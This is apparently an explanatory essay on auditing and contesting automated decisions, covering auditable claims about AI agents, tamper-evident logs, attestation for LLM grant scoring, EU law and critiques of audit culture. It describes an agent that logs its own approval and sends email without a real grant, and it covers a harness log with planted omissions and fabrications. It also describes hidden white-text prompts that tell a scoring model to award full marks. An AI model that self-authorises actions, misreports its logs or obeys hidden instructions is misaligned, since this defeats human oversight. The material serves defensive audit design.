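Whether a missing log entry matters depends on what the operator claims. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows an approach from professional assurance, where auditors ask before accepting a job whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can obtain the evidence. Zhao writes about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, but the reasoning applies to any automated system with a log.

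To be auditable, a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. All of this must be set before anyone examines the evidence, and the records must be obtainable. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies no policy version, actions, period, records or rule.

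Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. An auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, or grant, before the email goes out, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The evidence comes from three records, one written by the agent, one by an authorisation server when it issues grants, and one by a mail gateway that all external email must pass through.

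The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. A reader of the original sentence would probably not have expected either limit.

There are three possible verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one covered action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action, and each of those actions complied. In all other cases it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing. The gateway's log for March shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account:

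| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway a delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | Complied |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window; the server's complete log contains no grant | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a data migration | Undecidable |
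| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's log omits it and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

Email tx-23 is enough to contradict the firm's claim for the whole month. The user may well have meant to send it, but the only evidence is a confirmation recorded by the agent, which is the system being audited. Zhao is stricter here than many managers would be, and rightly, because an agent that can record its own approvals could act without permission. The verdict on tx-31 is more lenient. The approval may have existed and been lost with the log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake, but the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

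### Two histories, one log

From this case Zhao draws three conditions for supporting a claim:

1. Coverage: a record that the audited party does not write must capture every action the claim covers.
2. Authorisation: where the policy demands approval, an independent record must tie the approval to the details that matter, such as the recipient and the attachment.
3. Completeness beyond integrity: proof that nobody altered the log does not count as proof that the log is complete.

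The argument for logs that outsiders can verify assumes that the audited party writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never invents them. It also assumes that independent log writers, such as the gateway, are accurate and outside that party's control. In one possible history, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval, and logs both. In another, it sends a, b and c, has no approval for c, and logs only a and b. The agent's log is identical in both histories, although the claim that every email was approved is true only in the first.

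An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Greater skill, signatures or a hash chain would not change this. Signatures and hash chains protect a and b, which are the same in both histories.

By the same argument, refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. The claim has the form "for every x in S, x complied", where S is the set of covered actions. One x that did not comply makes it false, however little the auditor knows about the rest of S. To support the claim, the auditor has to know that no member of S is missing from the records. Refutation is harder when the violation is an absence. To show that c lacked approval, the auditor needs a complete log of approvals. Without one, c is in the same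 position as tx-31.

The gateway's log distinguishes the two histories because c appears in it only in the second. In the heating grant example, the phone network could serve as the gateway. It keeps its own record of the texts it delivered, which the council cannot edit. An auditor would compare the two records, looking for texts the council never logged and log entries with no matching text. Neither record would reveal a caseworker who pressured someone from a private phone. Zhao grants that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the check works only if nothing can bypass the gateway.

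Zhao cites some experimental support from a 2026 preprint on harnesses, the software that runs an agent. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

The weakest part of Zhao's model is that the second writer is not fully independent. In the example, separate teams run the agent, the gateway and the authorisation server, but all three belong to the same firm. This protects against a faulty agent or a careless team, but managers who wanted to deceive an auditor could pressure all three teams. A public body that wants outsiders to believe it would do better with a record kept by another organisation. Zhao has not tested the method, and the emails exist only for teaching.

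Even a perfect grant is limited evidence of human control, because it shows that someone approved this attachment for this recipient but not that she read it. Zhao warns that requiring separate approval for every action may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. People who click "approve" two hundred times a day tend to stop looking. Approving a well-defined batch may involve more thought and is just as easy to check.

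### What a decision record has to contain

An auditor who has every email still cannot say why the firm adopted P-7, or whether it was sensible. Decisions about people raise more such questions, and much of the answer lies outside the software. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, where judges review how an official reached a decision and seldom whether the result was right. They ask whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and avoided even the appearance of bias. A court can ask the same questions about an automated decision without understanding the model, provided that somebody kept the right records.

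Cobbe and colleagues call such a system reviewable. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own records. The right-hand column applies them to the heating grant.

| Stage | What it includes | What the council might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Minutes of the meeting that chose texts over home visits; the supplier's contract |
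| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training and testing | Why past housing benefit claims stand in for need; error rates by age group |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use and consequences | Each household's inputs, score and model version; what staff did next |
| Investigation | Audits and disclosures | Findings and remedies; who has looked at the log, and why |

They stress that the records must capture what actually happened, because practice tends to drift from the manual. Records can also be missing without bad faith, through what they call "unwitting opacity", because the people who build and run a system often do not think to write down the human side of it. A council may have every score its model produced but no record of the decision to set the threshold at 0.70.

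*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes what the record of a single decision must contain when the answer was not obvious and somebody had to settle it. Reviewability leaves the format of such records open. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain why the person or object received its status, see how far anyone may rely on that status, work the decision out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge the decision.

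A sufficient record would also include what a label does not establish, which is easy to leave out. If the council's file marks a household as "eligible", another department might assume that an official checked its income, when the household's score had only passed 0.70.

Brandes argues for ten questions that every decision record should answer. To test how far software can check the answers, he invented three complete records and made 164 faulty copies, each with a single defect. A standard format check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Three checks that he added catch more defects, but no check of the record alone can establish whether it is true. The European Union's format for explaining why a platform removed a post fully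 answers only four of the ten questions.

A truthful record must also be accurate about when it was written. American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. Brandes applies this to decision records. A record written months later may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from an excuse. The legal and cryptographic approaches help each other here. If the council had published a cryptographic commitment to its reasons on the day it set the threshold, it could later prove that it had not made them up for the court, although they might still not be the real ones. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records meant to hold them accountable.

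### Attestation for AI that scores grant applications

Zero-knowledge proofs work best for small, fixed calculations, but public bodies have begun to consider using large language models. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, discusses the case of an agency that uses such a model to score research proposals before a human panel decides. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring guide secret, because applicants would otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. A rejected applicant, though, may want proof that the approved model read the proposal she submitted. Bicakci judges that zero-knowledge proofs require far too much computation for routine use with models that have tens of billions of parameters.

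His alternative, remote attestation, relies on processors with a sealed area of memory that the operating system and the cloud company's staff cannot read. When the agency starts the scoring system there, the processor takes a fingerprint of everything it has loaded, including the model, the scoring guide and the instructions to the model, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. An outside verifier then compares it with a list of approved fingerprints that the agency published when it adopted its policy.

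For every proposal, the system then produces a signed and dated bundle containing the scores, the comments, and fingerprints of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the complete input to the model. The system cleans the text because applicants can hide instructions to award full marks, for instance in white letters on a white page. It removes hidden text and notes anything suspicious in the bundle. On appeal, an auditor can check that the approved model processed the file the applicant sent and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

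Bicakci acknowledges that a biased model or a poor scoring guide will pass every check as long as the agency uses it consistently. The evidence is also only as reliable as the chip, its firmware and the manufacturer's keys. An agency that keeps the list of approved fingerprints has a conflict of interest, so he would prefer an independent custodian. The panel's decision, which matters most to the applicant, is made outside the sealed area.

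The visa lottery suggests another gap. Language models often give different scores to the same text on different runs. An agency could score a proposal five times and file the bundle it liked best, and that bundle would still be genuine. To prevent this, the sealed system would have to fix its random choices in advance, or an independent record would have to count every run. Bicakci's paper presents a design but no working system or measurements of cost, so it is too early to say how such details would turn out.

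### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match.

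Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, such as a benefits office that uses the software. Six months is short for public services, because a household may not discover until a year later that a system passed it over, and by then the log entry may have been lawfully deleted.

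None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, high-risk systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public body could therefore run an older system for almost four more years without the logs that Article 12 calls for.

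Zhao mainly objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. An operator could comply with a log that it alone writes and controls. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has been in its final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September. Zhao had been unable to read either. A draft for AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules, requires tamper-evident logs. But its seven compulsory fields record the action an agent requested and not details such as the recipient, so a log could comply and still leave an auditor unable to match an approval to an email.

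### The danger to privacy

Even a log that the public cannot read puts people's privacy at risk. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may attract the police and surveillance programmes, and that a leak would hurt vulnerable people most. Verification can increase the risk, since an independent record gives a second organisation personal data. Cobbe and colleagues also doubt that recording everything would help auditors, who may be unable to find what matters in so much material.

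Commitments meet part of the objection, because the public needs to see only fingerprints. Zhao would also limit the second record to the fields that the verdict depends on. To check that the council stopped texting people who asked it to stop, an outside body needs phone numbers and times but not incomes or scores. These measures make the objection much less serious for a programme like the heating grant, because the council must hold most of the data anyway to send the texts.

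Deletion is harder to reconcile with auditing. Under European data protection law, organisations should delete personal data that they no longer need. If a chain links the fingerprints of entries instead of the entries themselves, the council can erase a household's details after a few years and outsiders can still verify the chain. But once the details are gone, the fingerprint shows only that the council recorded something about someone. Erasing them protects privacy but makes it harder to reopen an old case, and cryptography can't remove that trade-off. Somebody has to choose a retention period, preferably one longer than the time limit for appeals.

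### Following a bad rule faithfully

The other objection is that an operator can prove it followed a rule even when the rule is unfair. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Even a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful. They hope to prove some substantive properties too, such as that a credit score stays the same when the applicant's gender changes.

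Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools cannot prevent discrimination on their own, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. The council's model for the heating grant, for example, draws on housing benefit files. If people from one immigrant community rarely claim housing benefit, out of mistrust or because the forms are only in English, they will score low and receive no reminder, even if many of them are entitled to the grant. Because the model never uses ethnicity, the council could still publish a valid proof, for every household it failed to reach, that a different ethnicity in the file would not have changed the score.

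Despite Kim's point, the proofs are useful because they can rule out the suspicion that an official made exceptions for friends or enemies. People can then argue about the rule itself, but only if they know what it is, and the appeal of zero-knowledge proofs is that the operator can keep it secret. A family that loses out under a secret rule would have strong evidence that the council treated it like everyone else, but it could not say what was wrong with the rule until a court ordered the council to disclose it.

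## Two arguments that records are not enough

Suppose the council does disclose its rule and the family finds a mistake in it. Nothing changes until someone with authority over the grant agrees to correct it. Many lawyers and philosophers therefore care more about the right to contest a decision than about audits. Other critics, mostly sociologists and media scholars, doubt the value of auditing.

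### The right to be heard

In American law, due process usually requires the government to notify people and hear them before it takes away something important, such as a welfare payment. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was undermining this guarantee. One of her main examples is CBMS, a computer system for managing public benefits in Colorado, whose programmers changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code.

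Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts people as homeless even while they stay temporarily with someone else for less than ninety days, and homeless people can receive more food stamps. CBMS classifies the woman as not homeless. Her caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or the programmers may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives. The caseworker also had to enter whether she was a "beggar", which CBMS really did require although no federal or state policy called for it. Because the system kept no trail of the facts and rules behind its decisions, the woman cannot tell whether to dispute the caseworker's facts or the state's software.

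A hearing might not help much, since hearing officers are prone to automation bias too. Citron would train them to expect errors from software and make them explain in writing how much they relied on it. She would also require audit trails, so that people receive a notice they can answer.

Courts may hesitate to go further because of the cost. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, they decide how much procedure the government owes a person by weighing her interest, the likely benefit of extra procedure and the government's interests, including cost. If an expert would charge $40,000 to find a coding error that costs one claimant $3,000 a year, a court that looks only at her case will probably refuse to require the expert. But if the same error affects 2,000 claimants, the fee is less than 1 per cent of the $6 million they lose each year. Citron wants courts to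 count the other cases as well.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, object that American proposals concentrate on governing whole systems, for instance through audits and impact assessments. They argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. They classify such rights by whether the law fixes the details in advance or leaves them to later interpretation, and by whether it prescribes only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights.

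Two of their case studies show how much the design matters. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American cardholder who disputes a charge in time can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within ninety days. Under the American notice-and-takedown rules for online copyright, a platform usually removes the material first, so the person who posted it has to ask for it back and loses the audience in the meantime.

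### What a challenge needs

Imagine that the council has a second system, which suspends housing benefit when a model puts the chance that a tenant has undeclared earnings above 0.80. A tenant who scores 0.86 would need at least five things to challenge the suspension:

1. Notice: the council tells her that it has suspended her benefit, that a model played a part, and how long she has to object.
2. Reasons: it tells her which rule it applied and why it thinks her case falls under that rule.
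3. The inputs: she sees the data about her, which include wages from a bakery she left in March.
4. A reviewer with the power to change the result: someone who can restore her benefit, and not merely confirm that the software ran correctly.
5. A halt to the effects: the council keeps paying her until the review ends, since a tenant whom the landlord evicts in May gains little from winning in September.

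A halt costs money, because the council may never recover payments to people who turn out not to be entitled. American law has accepted this cost for some benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stops welfare payments, and Citron notes that courts apply the same requirement to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, reports that guidance on European data protection law treats contesting a decision as an internal review afterwards. The reviewer may well work for the council. Researchers who study how people use computers define contesting more broadly, to include influencing a decision while the system is making it.

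The tenant also doesn't need to prove her whole case at once. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. Learning that the model was very uncertain about people like her could justify a review, but it would not show that she had no undeclared earnings.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

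The council could describe exactly how the model arrived at 0.86 without showing that it was right to stop her benefit. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer base their work on this distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, and a justification, which gives reasons to accept it, judged against a standard outside the system, such as housing benefit law. In Brandes's summary of their view, explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate. Above all, operators must be able to justify the decisions and people must be able to contest them. *Explainability and Justification of Automatic-Decision Making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to study university admissions in France.

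Muralidharan and Savulescu apply a similar idea to transparency, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing how the algorithm works. The model's internal weights would probably be of little use to the tenant if the council cannot tell her what she did wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out which evidence should change an operator's mind. Let y be 1 if the tenant has undeclared earnings and 0 if not. Let x be the true facts about her and p(x) the real probability of undeclared earnings among people with those facts. The council knows neither y nor p, so it applies a model p̂ to the data on file, x̃, and suspends her benefit if p̂(x̃) exceeds the threshold τ = 0.80.

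The decision can be wrong in two ways. The tenant may have no undeclared earnings, in which case the decision does not match y. Or p(x) may actually be below 0.80, so that the council would have decided differently with correct data and accurate probabilities. The table applies each kind of evidence to her case.

| Evidence | In the tenant's case | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation that conflicts with common sense | A software tool indicates that a longer record of honest declarations would have raised her score | The model is wrong about some similar tenants, but perhaps not about her |
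| Equally good models that disagree | Another model, with just as much support, gives her 0.64 | The council has no good ground for relying on the model that counted against her |
| Incorrect data | Her score falls to 0.31 once the council removes the bakery wages | The true facts do not support a suspension |
| Overruling evidence the model ignored | Tax records and a letter from the bakery show that she has earned nothing since March | She did not do what the council suspected |

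Software tools that explain a model's results mostly supply the weakest kind of evidence, shown in the top row. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such tools can reveal errors in cases close to a person's own, but do not give sufficient grounds to overturn the decision about her. The other three kinds of evidence give the council reason, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. That matters because people settle most of these disputes by negotiation, not in court.

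The approach takes the council's aims and threshold as given, a limit that Freiesleben and colleagues accept. The tenant therefore could not use it to argue that 0.80 is too low a threshold for stopping someone's rent money. Henin and Le Métayer's framework starts from norms, but Freiesleben and colleagues consider it hard to apply because someone must first write all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument.

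An operator can also abuse explanations. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that an operator can word an explanation so that fewer people contest the decision.

### What European law provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as is common for public bodies, Article 22 requires only that this law contain suitable safeguards.

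The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an operator can have an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it.

Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes a legal controversy over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The Court largely settled this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles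 actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such an explanation too weak to overturn a decision, though it could still prompt a review or reveal an incorrect entry.

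Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to ask what part an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems, even when an official makes the final choice. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

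| What a challenge needs | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Articles 13 and 14: the operator must disclose that it makes such decisions automatically | Article 26: the deployer must tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them |
| Reasons | Article 15: the logic involved | Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Inputs | Articles 15 and 16: a copy of one's data, and correction of errors | No separate right |
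| A reviewer with power | Article 22: human intervention, if the operator relies on a contract or consent | Article 85: a complaint to a regulator, which is not an appeal |
| A halt to the effects | Article 18: limits on using disputed data during a check, though the decision may stand | None |

Neither law guarantees that the tenant keeps her benefit during the dispute. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) also points out that the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act contain no guidelines for turning their provisions into system requirements.

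Operators who must give reasons can still give poor ones. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they restrict a post or an account. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms, checking a language model's coding of them. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, but it shows how an operator can fill in a form without giving people any reasoning they can contest.

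### What individual appeals miss

People who favour audits reply that appeals reveal only the errors that someone contests. Suppose a fault in the payroll data leads the council to suspend 400 tenants' benefit wrongly. If one in twenty appeals and reviewers restore the benefit of 15 of those 20, the other 385 still go without. An auditor with the full log might find in an afternoon that 300 of the 400 work for agencies that pay by the week, a pattern no single tenant could see. People whom the heating grant system passes over don't receive a decision they could appeal against.

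Colorado's system, CBMS, made this problem worse. Citron reports that it could not produce a list of people whose benefits it had ended, so an official who discovered an error in one case would have struggled to find other cases with the same error.

Adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, according to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. This is a serious objection to having officials second-guess every score. The objection is weaker when a tenant brings a letter from her former employer, because the reviewer then has information that the model lacked.

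Supporters of a right to contest decisions can accept much of this. Kaminski and Urban want that right alongside systemic regulation, and Citron also proposes opening the code and having independent experts design test cases. She thinks a single hearing can correct thousands of decisions if it exposes a fault in the code. But this works only if the operator has to reopen the other cases. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won individual appeals for years while the government kept raising unlawful debts against others.

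### Organisations that learn to be audited

Critics of auditing start with its effects inside the organisation. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Inspectors could not watch every lesson or operation, so they checked each organisation's own controls, such as its procedures, targets and paperwork. Organisations then reshaped themselves to give inspectors something to check.

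Power describes two ways an audit can go wrong. An organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, for example by hiring a compliance officer whose reports the benefits team never reads. Or the audit may start to determine how the work is done. Caseworkers at the council might send more texts and make fewer home visits because the log has a field for texts but none for visits.

Power also thinks that audits often produce more comfort than knowledge. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people usually call for better audits and seldom ask whether auditing works. Zhao's auditable claims have this problem too. A firm that learns to promise only what a mail gateway can record may pass every check while the conduct people worry about falls outside its claims.

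Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related case against transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They criticise the assumption that seeing inside a system lets people understand it and therefore control it. The most important of their ten limits here is that disclosure may have no connection to power. If every household could read the 0.70 threshold but no court, regulator or election could change it, publication might only make people cynical.

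Ananny and Crawford also warn that an operator can hide important facts among many trivial ones, that disclosure can harm vulnerable people, and that a system may change faster than anyone can study it. Relying on transparency leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, which favors people with time and education. They would rather examine the whole system, including the people and institutions around it, than only the code. For the heating grant, that would mean asking who chose texts over home visits and who could reverse that choice.

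### How record-keeping changes work

Power, and Ananny and Crawford, mostly offer arguments and examples. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues asked people who work with algorithmic systems what record-keeping does in practice. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed reviewability, so they are not opponents of records.

Chappidi and colleagues start from the computer scientist Philip Agre's 1993 idea of capture. To track an activity by computer, an organisation first breaks it into units and decides how they fit together. It then makes people work in that pattern, installs the means to record them, and analyses the results. Records made for accountability can reshape an activity in the same way. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of office attendance. When employers counted badge swipes, some employees began "coffee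 badging", or swiping in and leaving soon after. Amazon then redefined a visit as at least two hours.

For the survey, they recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They screened this group for people who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, and gave those people the full survey until they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries and many industries, and most had five years' experience or less.

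Eighty-seven per cent said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight per cent said this record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. For example, some colleagues became more careful. But 23 per cent said that employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One respondent described people who made mass changes to data to meet their targets and reversed them after the audit. A hash chain would preserve both changes, but an auditor who looked only at the figures on audit day would miss them.

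The survey also suggests that an organisation can watch its own staff closely and still know little about the people its system affects. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, more than the 31 per cent who mentioned legal and regulatory compliance. Some wrote of colleagues who became depressed or less focused, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". Forty-one per cent said their organisation recorded information about the system's users, but only 9 per cent said it did so for other people affected by the system's outcomes.

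These figures are at most suggestive, because the respondents were volunteers from an online panel who reported on their own workplaces, and the survey had no comparison group without record-keeping. The survey can show that evasion and monitoring occur, but not how common they are in public bodies.

### Stopping a system instead of documenting it

Chappidi and colleagues ask lawmakers to examine record-keeping rules more critically and do not call for any system to close. Others take the distrust of auditing further and argue that some interventions should stop. If a system's purpose is harmful, or if nobody could repair the damage in time, a complete log only provides a more precise record of the harm. Suppose the council used face recognition to follow benefit claimants around town. Recording every match accurately would not answer the main objection, which is that the council should not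 be following them.

Some governments have acted on this view. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, 2021) treats bans and moratoria as a type of accountability policy. It cites restrictions on face recognition in Portland, Oakland and San Francisco. Morocco chose a moratorium, meant to last until suitable safeguards existed. A permanent ban, by contrast, implies that better safeguards could not make the system acceptable.

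An impact assessment before launch could also lead an agency to drop a system, but an agency that assesses its own plan in private has little reason to abandon it. The same study found that most assessments were internal and did not substantively involve the affected communities, and that agencies often withheld the assessments from the public.

Critics of auditing and supporters of contesting nearly agree on this point. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends designing for contestability from the moment an agency decides whether to use an automated system. It also recommends letting people present legally relevant facts that the system leaves out.

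### What the critics owe to records

The critics of auditing themselves needed records to make their case. Citron learned much of what she reports about Colorado and Texas from a state auditor and an inspector general. Official reviewers found that the systems could not show how they had reached their decisions. She also filed a public records request for Colorado's decision tables and the programmers' notes, but received only the corrections to the tables. She could therefore document changes to the rules but could not tell whether programmers or officials had come up with the "beggar" question.

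The critics can answer that this evidence came from outside reviewers with legal powers, not from the paperwork organisations produce to pass an audit. That is a good reason to prefer independent records and inspectors who can demand answers, but not to keep fewer records.

Enforcing a ban also requires records. If a city forbids face recognition, someone must be able to inspect the police department's contracts, software and search logs to find out whether it has stopped using the technology.

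## Can records show that an intervention is not coercive?

Operators often answer calls for a ban by saying that nobody has to take part. If true, this is a good answer, because people who can safely refuse have some protection even against a badly designed programme. But whether it is true depends on what happens to people who refuse, and operators usually keep much better records of those who accept.

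### The baseline test

In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a person's options with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes refusing worse than the baseline, while an offer makes accepting better and leaves refusing as it was. A council threatens a tenant if it writes, "Come to our budgeting class or we will stop your housing benefit". If it instead promises her a £20 voucher for attending, it is making an offer, because she loses nothing by staying at home.

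"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses what ought to happen as the baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to leave her worse off than she has a right to be, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

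A public intervention is coercive if refusing it leaves a person worse off than she was entitled to be. An auditor cannot determine this from a log alone. Suppose a council has wrongly withheld a tenant's benefit for three months and now offers to release it if she attends a class. The log would show a payment that followed attendance, which looks like a reward. The auditor would also need to know the benefit rules to recognise the threat to keep withholding money she was owed.

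The test also leaves out fear that the operator did not intend. A parent may accept help because she wrongly believes she will be investigated if she refuses. She then acts as she would under a threat, although nobody has threatened her. A log of every message the operator sent her may not show how she understood them.

### The traces of coercion, manipulation and influence

Manipulation works by exploiting a weakness in how someone decides. *Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. Other philosophers object that some manipulation is open, such as a guilt trip that the victim recognises and gives in to anyway. A definition that includes open manipulation is more useful for an audit, since an operator could otherwise avoid the charge by disclosing its methods. Mere influence, such as true information, honest arguments and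 open offers, leaves people's options and judgement intact.

The heating grant from earlier sections could involve any of the three.

| | What the council might do | Traces in the records | What the log may not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Cut another benefit if a household ignores the text | The wording of the text; a refusal followed by a lost payment | A threat that a caseworker makes by phone; whether the payment was due anyway |
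| Manipulation | Invent a deadline, or send texts late at night because tired people agree more often | Text versions, sending times, the data used to choose them, results of trials | Why staff chose that version |
| Mere influence | Send a true reminder with a link to the form | The text, its delivery and any reply | Whether the person read or believed it |

An auditor can easily catch an invented deadline by comparing the text with the grant's published rules. The late-night texts are harder to recognize as manipulative, because their timing seems innocent until the auditor finds the trial in which the council learned that people agree more readily at eleven in the evening. Evidence of manipulation is therefore more likely to be in records of how the council designed the campaign than in the log of what it sent.

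### Hello Baby

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a voluntary programme for parents of newborns called Hello Baby. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) also investigates child abuse and neglect, so parents have good reason to wonder what happens if they refuse. The department's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* explains why the county wanted to reach families early. Between 2009 and 2016, almost 80 per cent of the children who died in cases linked to abuse or neglect were under three. In half of the cases of serious injury or death, nobody had ever referred the family to child welfare.

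Parents hear about the programme in hospital and then receive a postcard at home. They have two weeks to opt out of scoring, by post, online or by phone. DHS scores everyone else, usually four to six weeks after the birth.

*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from the records of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015. The model uses birth, child welfare, homelessness and criminal justice records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home before the age of three. Each family gets a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5 per cent of births.

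At first, only families with a score of 20 qualified for the most intensive support. A social worker and a family engagement specialist help them with anything from nappies to eviction or drug treatment, for up to three years. The county later extended this tier to families with a score of 19, according to *Hello Baby*, Lysy's retelling of a federal report on the programme. An auditor would therefore need to know which rule applied when a family received its offer.

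Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) covers 30,682 births from September 2020 to June 2023. The model placed 6,218 families in the two tiers that receive personal outreach, and 2,355 families enrolled. Not all of the other 3,863 or so refused. Some never answered, and Lysy reports that the county's contact details were often out of date. A log that records only "not enrolled" does not distinguish a mother who said no from one whose phone number had changed, so it cannot be used to check how the county treats refusal.

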